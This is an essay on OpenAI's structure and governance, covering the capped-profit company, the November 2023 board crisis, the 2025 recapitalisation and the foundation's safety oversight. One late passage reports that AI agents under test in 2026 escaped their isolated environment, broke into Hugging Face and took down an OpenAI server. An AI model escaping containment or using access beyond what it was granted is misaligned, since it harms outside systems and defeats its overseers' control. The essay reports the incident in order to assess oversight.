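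The lack of equity made the shortage worse. Nearly 80% of Goodfellow's pay at Google was in stock, which a company can issue without spending cash. A nonprofit can pay market salaries, and a committee of disinterested directors set the salaries of OpenAI's top staff by looking at comparable pay, according to OpenAI's *SCHEDULE O* for 2018. But OpenAI had to raise nearly all the money from donations. Stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX could help pay a few dozen people, but the founders could hardly have supplied enough for hundreds.

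By the summer of 2017 the founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company. Talks over its terms failed that autumn because Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever replied that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's terms could lead to one. All three feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being. The founders then considered selling a cryptocurrency, but members of the safety team had concerns and Musk refused to support it.

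In a January 2018 email, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote that keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit. He also wrote that wealthy people had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. Just over a year later, OpenAI created a company they could invest in.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced the new company, OpenAI LP, which had about 100 employees. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without running it.

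The nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' financial interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay out profits. Three of the eight directors at the launch, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company.

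Investors and employees, as the limited partners, signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the structure also "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

Investors put in money in return for a share of profits up to a limit. Employees got profit units, which are claims on future profits, instead of ordinary start-up shares. These units were also capped, but OpenAI's announcement gave no formula for the cap. An investor's cap can be a multiple of their investment, but employees mostly contribute work, so their cap needs a different basis. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, this excess would be far more than it owed investors and employees.

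Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times the donations OpenAI had raised in four years. Vanian (2019) reported that Altman still expected to need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", and compared this with the $4.6 billion a year raised by the charity United Way. The nonprofit's tax returns kept describing its goal as unconstrained by financial return until the 2024 filing, which shortened the mission to one sentence.

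### How high the cap was

First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would get anything the stake earned above that limit, so it would receive $500 million if the stake earned $1.5 billion and nothing if it earned $900 million.

Many people thought the limit was too high to matter. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes an Observer article that said the limit "might as well not exist". In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020), the AI researcher Irpan compared the limit to the returns on a very early investment in a start-up.

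OpenAI's growth has since made the cap look less generous. Its valuation rose from about $20 billion in October 2022 to $300 billion in 2025. At that valuation, an investment made when OpenAI was worth less than $3 billion would have grown more than 100-fold on paper, ignoring dilution from shares issued later. The original cap could therefore have limited the first investors' profits if OpenAI had not removed it in 2025.

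Outsiders could not calculate the nonprofit's likely share, because OpenAI published only the cap for the first round. It negotiated later caps with each investor and said it expected them to be lower because the risk was falling. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported only that later investors would have different caps. The online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* collects later information, including Altman's remark in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Caps this low would have limited returns much sooner than the first one. With a cap of eight times, for example, an investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $8 billion.

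The post also cites reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, a cap would double in about four years and grow sixfold in ten. Over those ten years, the limit on a first-round investor's return from $10 million would rise from $1 billion to $6.2 billion. An investment growing by less than 20% a year would never reach its cap. Every extra dollar for investors would have come out of the nonprofit's share.

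### The Charter and the promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, before it had any investors. The Charter states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also gives OpenAI a reason to compete for researchers, stating that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

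OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that nears AGI first, and to help it instead, is often called the assist clause. It addresses the danger of a race that leaves no time for safety, and it covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI, and it could refuse on any of these grounds. Researchers disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, so OpenAI could nearly always have found experts who put the rival's chance of building it within two years below one half. A rival moving fast enough to get that close might also have seemed too reckless to qualify.

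The nonprofit's board was in the best position to enforce the clause. It controlled the company, whose main duty was to advance the Charter's aims. Investors and employees had signed agreements that would have made it harder to sue over lost profits. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organization under the Charter even if investors got nothing.

Nobody outside OpenAI had comparable power. The Charter was not part of the certificate of incorporation, and a rival lab had no contract entitling it to OpenAI's help. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI had registered as a charity, and Delaware could act if it abandoned its charitable purpose. But they would have had to show that helping the rival was the only reasonable way to serve humanity, and OpenAI's directors could reply that they would do more good by continuing to compete.

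Altman (2026) leaves the promise out of *Our principles* and expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) pointed out the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

### Did employee equity protect the mission or weaken it?

OpenAI would probably not have stayed at the frontier without something like the 2019 structure. The Allen Institute for AI started a year before OpenAI with similar aims and comparable funding, and it is still a nonprofit. It now works mostly on things that companies neglect, such as tools to detect illegal fishing and track wildlife. One of its directors told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that staff could earn more elsewhere and stayed because they cared about the work, but that this "only goes so far". Staff who left EleutherAI,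 a smaller nonprofit lab, for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have tripled or quadrupled their pay. These nonprofits have kept to their missions but have little influence over how the most capable models develop. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, grew from about 100 people in 2019 to 770 in November 2023.

OpenAI also justified the cap on safety grounds, writing that limiting returns would remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit at the risk of releasing something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap has this effect only on people whose returns are close to it, and most employees' returns in these years were probably well below their caps.

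Equity also gave employees more to lose if the board put the mission first. Suppose OpenAI decides to stop competing and help a rival. A researcher with only a salary of $300,000 loses little, since another lab will soon hire them. A colleague with the same salary and profit units worth $5 million could lose the $5 million. If that colleague values the mission at $600,000 a year, like the researcher in the earlier example, $5 million is more than eight years of that value. The agreement they signed makes it harder for them to sue, but they still have a financial reason to oppose the decision.

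Altman's 2015 plan would have avoided this, because Y Combinator stock would have kept most of its value whatever happened to OpenAI. But the capped-profit company tied the staff's wealth to the lab's commercial success. Its conflict-of-interest rules applied to the directors' votes, not to the hundreds of employees whose work the directors depended on.

There is little direct evidence of how equity affected people's decisions before 2023, but two of the founders described one case. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. This was why they had not challenged Musk's demand for control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" The prospect influenced them even though they were among the people most committed to the mission and the equity did not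 yet exist. They recognized the problem and rejected the deal, so the prospect of money only delayed their objection.

In the same email, they disagreed with Musk that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They argued that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. This may be true when one person resigns, but in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, about nine in ten employees threatened to leave together.

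## Why OpenAI's staff could reverse their board's decision in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night, Altman was returning to the job and three of the four were leaving the board. The board reversed its decision after almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor.

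Much of the first-hand evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Witnesses spoke under oath, but about two years or more after the events, and several had reputations or large shareholdings to protect.

### The board's legal power

The nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). A majority of them could add or remove directors, and the board was "answerable only to itself", as *Non-profit motives* put it. Frazier (2025) notes in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that the capped-profit company the board controlled had to put the mission before profit.

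Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. It had the right to approve major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents. GeekWire's examples do not include the choice of chief executive, and the board did not consult Microsoft about that choice.

Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025. He waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several people left the board. He then sent the independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

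OpenAI (2023) said in its announcement only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner later testified that the cause was a pattern of behavior, including resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single incident (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In a deposition quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the board's decision. In one, Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release. In another, he had allegedly misreported legal advice on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

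The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with McCauley's testimony if the directors objected to being misled about safety reviews rather than to a dangerous product. But the two directors who commissioned the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

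### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors planned in secret. Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". On Thursday night they told Mira Murati, the technology chief, of their decision; they had chosen her as interim chief executive. Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Altman testified that he called this "a terrible way to execute it".

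By Friday night Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned, along with a handful of other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

On Saturday, Microsoft prepared the legal papers for a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday, the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

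The employees' letter followed on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the text, which said that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". The employees said they would leave "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, four days after he had put his name to the dismissal. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), but the three independent directors were still holding out.

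They settled on Tuesday. OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Microsoft had already influenced the choice of directors, because Altman had texted Nadella and Scott about candidates and they had rejected some.

The old board won some concessions. The letter had demanded that all the directors resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman agreed to an investigation and did not regain a board seat until March 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Summers, but Altman accepted the deal.

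### What each side would have had without a deal

A party that can do well without an agreement has less reason to concede. The table compares each side's likely position if Altman had not returned.

| Party | What it would have kept | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Jobs at Microsoft, probably with replacement equity | A planned sale of shares; the future value of their OpenAI equity |
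| Altman | A job at Microsoft leading much of the same team | The leadership of OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Its license to OpenAI's technology and many of its staff | Much of the value of its investment, plus the cost of hiring the staff |
| The board | Legal control of OpenAI and its models | Nearly all the people who could run and improve them |

Employees had an immediate financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, were set to buy their shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and nobody had yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

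Microsoft could make up much of this loss. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though some held far more than others. OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of paying for employees' equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The letter mentions jobs at Microsoft but not equity, so many signatories may not have known how much Microsoft was prepared to spend.

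Few other companies could have made such an offer. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft had rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI. A team that moved there could probably have kept using the technology it had built, on the same cloud computers. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would be worse. Altman testified that he would have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, as California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports.

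Anthropic was the board's best hope of a replacement team. Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and the other directors were much more supportive, but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft's right to approve mergers would probably have been another obstacle. Even if Anthropic and Microsoft had agreed, Anthropic would have needed either to persuade OpenAI's staff to stay or to do their work in addition to its own.

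The directors could also have let OpenAI fail. According to Sutskever, when executives told them this would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, which doesn't require OpenAI to survive, so Toner's position was defensible. It should also have helped the board in the negotiations, since a threat to destroy the company has little effect on directors who are willing to lose it.

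Microsoft's offer greatly weakened this position. If OpenAI had collapsed and its staff had scattered, Altman might at least have been kept away from frontier research for a while. With Microsoft ready to hire them, the same people could have continued the same work under Altman at an ordinary corporation, with no mission board supervising them. The directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost most of their influence over how its former staff developed AI.

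The employees also needed the board, because only the directors could lawfully reinstate Altman. Moving to Microsoft would have been disruptive for everyone, which may be why the directors could still get an investigation and a say in who replaced them.

### Why nearly everyone signed

Signing the letter made sense even for an employee with no strong opinion about Altman. Suppose an engineer has OpenAI equity worth $5 million at the tender price and expects Microsoft to replace $3 million of it. If most colleagues stay, the engineer loses $2 million by leaving. If most leave, the OpenAI equity might become almost worthless, so the engineer is about $3 million better off at Microsoft. The engineer does best if the board gives in, which preserves the full $5 million without a move to Microsoft.

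Signing made that result more likely and risked little, since employees could sign without resigning. The fact that 97% signed is therefore poor evidence of how many would have gone to Microsoft. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

Some employees were clearly loyal to Altman, since they were already promising to resign on Friday night, two days before Microsoft's public offer. But loyalty can't explain all the signatures, because Murati and Sutskever both signed after complaining about Altman to the board. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. She testified that she had still wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

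Sutskever also said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying it would serve the mission, but he said this was "definitely" not one of them. When asked, he said he had not been concerned about losing his equity. His vested stake was worth about $4 billion, so he had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival whether or not he was thinking about it.

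Other employees' belief in the mission is also hard to separate from their interest in money. In the letter, they accused the board of having "undermined our mission and company", yet they threatened to move to Microsoft, which answers to ordinary shareholders. Someone devoted to the mission could still have signed in the hope that the board would back down and nobody would have to leave, but a colleague who cared only about the tender offer would also have signed.

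The evidence of peer pressure is mostly indirect. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". Field recalls in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that employees posted hearts online in support of Altman, along with the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Once only about 23 people had not signed, refusing would have been conspicuous. However, McCauley was repeating what others had told the board, and many of the public messages were probably sincere.

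There is better evidence that the board lost support by not explaining itself. In their letter, employees complained that the directors had "never provided any evidence" for their allegations, according to Newsio's *Majority of OpenAI employees threaten to quit and join Microsoft* (2023). Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Even Shear, whom they had just hired, threatened to resign unless they provided evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

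The directors had evidence for their decision, but it would have been difficult to publish because much of it came from Murati. She texted Nadella that she was "not putting my name on this", apparently about a board statement defending the decision. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had contributed to the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would help decide the outcome.

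The board had also not tested parts of its case. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's second-hand accounts without checking them with the people involved. Toner testified that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side. A detailed public statement might have given Altman something to rebut.

Secrecy made the dismissal possible but left the board unprepared for the reaction. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

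### What might have changed the result

A legal commentary in Lawfare concludes that companies should do more to insulate a mission's guardians from the profit motive and the company hierarchy. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that too much insulation is dangerous because guardians who answer to nobody can harm both investors and the mission. It gives OpenAI as an example.

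OpenAI's independent directors were already well protected from investors, who could neither elect nor remove them. The pressure on them came through the staff, whom the largest investor was offering to hire. Stronger legal protection would have made the directors harder to replace, but it would not have stopped the staff from leaving.

Employees would probably have reversed the board's decision even without the tender offer. They would have had less to lose that month, but their equity would still have depended on OpenAI's success, and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive.

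The board might have persuaded more employees by explaining its decision publicly, especially with Murati's support. Even a few hundred people willing to stay would have made leaving look less inevitable to the rest. But employees might have read the evidence and still preferred Altman. Many of the allegations have since become public, and he remains chief executive.

The negotiations would probably have changed most if Microsoft had not been ready to hire the staff. During the crisis, Murati told Nadella it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Without Microsoft, employees could still have gone to those rivals, but they would have had to negotiate separately and might have ended up on different teams. Their threat to leave would have been slower to carry out and less certain, and the board could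 have tried to persuade people to stay one at a time. OpenAI might still have lost enough of them to fall behind.

A mission board can therefore survive a threat like this if enough staff will stay to keep the lab running. It can improve its chances by investigating fully before it acts and by choosing a successor who will defend the decision in public. Both steps require telling more people about the plan, which increases the risk that the chief executive will find out and stop it.

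Hiring all of OpenAI's staff would now cost much more. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion was about 29% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. The same share of the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay and O'Brien reported in May 2026 would be about $250 billion. A rival could still hire the few dozen researchers who would be hardest for OpenAI to replace. The other staff would be unlikely to find an employer that would replace their equity, so they would have even more reason to oppose a board decision that threatened its value.

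## OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation and what its foundation can still do

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and completed a different one on October 28. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. But investors and employees now own ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn.

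### From the first plan to the final deal

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's nonprofit on the public's behalf, and OpenAI could not easily reorganize over their objections. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out, and Rob Bonta of California ran his own investigation.

Public opposition grew in April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Jennings and Bonta, asked them to stop the plan. Its signatories included legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and three Nobel Prize winners. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent Bonta a separate petition.

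On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The announcement, quoted in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, credited "civic leaders" and talks with both attorneys general. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, said in the episode that the speed of the reversal surprised her. The open letter was only weeks old, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the plan for seven months, so pressure from the officials probably mattered more than publicity from the letter.

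In the final deal, a recapitalization, OpenAI's owners exchanged their old claims on the company for new shares. The foundation received 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, worth about $235 billion at the same valuation. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel verifies, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft's earlier license had excluded AGI.

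### What the foundation got in place of the caps

Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to all profit above the caps. It now owns a fixed number of shares. Which arrangement pays it more depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and employees to $2 trillion in total (OpenAI never published the real figure). If OpenAI's lifetime profits were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If profits were $10 trillion, it would have received $8 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements would pay the same if profits were about $2.7 trillion.

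The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take average growth of nearly 17% a year. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" in that case, but its description of the warrant gives no formula for the number of shares.

The foundation therefore gained money in ordinary outcomes but gave up much of what it would have received in the most extreme one, which was the outcome the caps were for. In 2020 Altman said AGI might capture so much value that it was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), defended the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* by arguing that the nonprofit would have major resources "before AGI arrives". He also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

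Having money early helps the foundation only if it spends that money early. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of a stake then worth nearly $200 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of the deal's first ten months, called this pace surprising because Altman expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

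### What ordinary shares offered recruits

OpenAI says the new structure helps it "raise capital and attract and retain the talent needed to advance the mission". It also cited recruitment in 2019 to justify the capped structure, which it said would "attract employees with startup-like equity". Its staff grew about fortyfold from then to 2025, so the caps did not prevent it from hiring.

Removing the cap was probably worth much less to a new recruit than it sounds. Suppose a researcher joined when OpenAI was worth $500 billion and received a grant worth $2 million. A cap of eight times the grant's initial value would have limited them to $16 million, which the grant would reach only if OpenAI were worth $4 trillion. If they thought OpenAI had a 1% chance of reaching $10 trillion, which would make an uncapped grant worth $40 million, the cap would cost them 1% of $24 million, or $240,000 on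 average. OpenAI could have made up for this with a grant about an eighth larger.

People whose units were already close to a cap, mainly early investors and perhaps some of the first employees, had much more to gain. They no longer needed a reason to join, but the caps might have made them less worried about slowing the company down for safety.

Ordinary shares are also easier to value. To compare a capped unit with Google stock, a candidate had to guess how the cap would work and whether the board would use its power to cancel equity for safety reasons. Employees had been able to sell some of their capped units in tender offers, but OpenAI can list ordinary shares on a stock market, where employees could sell them without waiting for such an offer.

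The need for capital is a stronger justification. Not For Private Gain's letter cites reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the caps. If those reports are right, OpenAI needed ordinary shares to pay for computing power, which researchers also want. The change would then have helped OpenAI recruit mostly through the computing power it could buy with investors' money, rather than by letting employees earn more than a cap allowed.

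### The foundation's powers

The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the rights these shares carry. With them, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, weaken the Class N rights or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.

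The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the memorandum calls for a contract giving the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings.

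The rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission applies just to safety and security matters, so its reach depends on what counts as safety. Holding back a model for more testing clearly counts. Decisions about how much computing power safety researchers receive, or how much OpenAI pays to keep them, might or might not count. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly defined the term.

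The foundation, the company's directors and the attorneys general each enforce different parts of the deal.

| Term | Who uses or applies it | Who can act if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The foundation's board | California's attorney general, under the memorandum |
| Approving a sale or a change of mission | The foundation's board | California's attorney general, who must get 21 days' notice |
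| Halting a release | The safety committee | The foundation, under its contract with the company; California's attorney general |
| Considering only the mission in safety matters | The company's directors | The foundation, by replacing them; California's attorney general |
| Serving the charitable purpose | The foundation's directors | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

Bonta would take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. The 21 days' notice gives him time to prepare a legal challenge, but not a veto. In Delaware, Jennings made similar commitments a condition of not objecting to the deal. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

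Employees are not parties to either agreement. A researcher who joined OpenAI because of these commitments cannot enforce them under the memorandum and would have to persuade an attorney general to act.

### The open letter's objections

Not For Private Gain mainly argued, in April 2025, that OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. It said that control over a leading lab serves this purpose better than any amount of money, so the nonprofit could not properly sell that control. It also objected that only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation over the balance between profit and mission, and most stockholders have reason to want more profit. It listed six safeguards that the first plan would remove or put in doubt. The final deal restored some of them.

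| Safeguard | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | No | Only in safety and security matters |
| Attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to the public | No | Yes for the foundation's directors, but not the company's |
| The nonprofit owns profit above a cap | Reportedly no | No; it has a 26% stake and a warrant |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown | Yes, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
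| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not by default | Neither state's terms include this |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer rival close to AGI | Unknown | The company must publish the Charter, which contains the promise |

OpenAI conceded the letter's main point when it kept the nonprofit in control, but it did not accept that its critics had understood the company. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which answered the separate petition, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles. In October, it described the final structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

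### Can the foundation use its control?

Chan Loui welcomed the reversal in May 2025 but wanted to know how the nonprofit would exercise control. OpenAI had said the nonprofit would be a "large" shareholder, which suggested it would not have a majority. She argued that it could still control safety decisions if it had special voting rights, and the Class N shares later provided some of these rights. Her biggest concern was whether the board would get "full and candid information" about how the company develops its technology, because the events of November 2023 had shown that it might not.

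Nine of the foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company. They should have plenty of information, but they may find it hard to be independent. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that most of the foundation's directors would be voting on their own removal if the foundation wanted to replace the company's board. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer a request for details on how it would protect the foundation's independence.

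Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, are the two directors who serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on that board, which might mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. But even critics count Christiano's appointment as meeting the requirement. He also serves on the safety committee, and he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

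Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which criticizes the deal, lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo have personal stakes. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. These ties don't prove that anyone has put private interests first, but they make the company's own test of independence less reassuring.

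Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit tried to do so and failed. Kolter's testimony in 2026 provides some more modest evidence of control. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance, and that its requests for information had delayed others. The testimony, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, doesn't include the length of the delays or the reasons for them.

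A harder case came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, according to Not For Private Gain, the agents brought down one of OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI fixed the problem and restarted the tests three days later. The committee's power to halt a release was little use because staff were making quick decisions about unreleased models. Its wider power to oversee model development covered the tests, but its members could use it only if they learned of the problem in time.

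It is not publicly known whether they did. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The company must supply whatever people and technology the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. The foundation could therefore ask for a permanent safety staff. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, however, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said it was the company that "ensures safety".

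The committee has one advantage over the board of 2023, which is that it can order short delays without giving employees a reason to leave. Employees lose much less from a delayed model than from the loss of a chief executive and a tender offer. But a long halt could reduce the value of everyone's shares, and a rival could offer employees jobs working on a model it was still allowed to release.

The foundation would also lose money if OpenAI lost value. In 2023, the nonprofit had no large endowment to protect, and its directors could argue that OpenAI's collapse would be consistent with the mission. If OpenAI's value halved today, the foundation would lose about $100 billion that it could have spent on health and AI safety. The company's directors are not allowed to consider that loss in a safety decision, because the foundation is a stockholder. But the foundation's directors could reasonably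 believe that its grants serve the mission, so the deal has given them a respectable reason to avoid a conflict with the company.

### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. The change was in the nonprofit's tax return for 2024, which cut the mission description to the one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

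A tax return describes a nonprofit's mission, but the certificate of incorporation defines its legal purpose. In April 2025, six months before the deal, Not For Private Gain's letter quoted a sentence from OpenAI's certificate that is nearly the same as the one in the shorter tax return. The memorandum then required the mission in the certificate to stay as it was. The shorter description on the tax return therefore moved closer to OpenAI's legal purpose and did not weaken that purpose.

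OpenAI removed a public promise about safety from its mission statement in the same period as it accepted a binding safety rule in its certificate of incorporation. The rule has more legal force, but few people outside the company will have heard of it. The old wording may still have mattered to recruits, who are more likely to read a mission statement than a certificate of incorporation.

### Musk's lawsuit

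Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had helped fund into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the conversion and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion.

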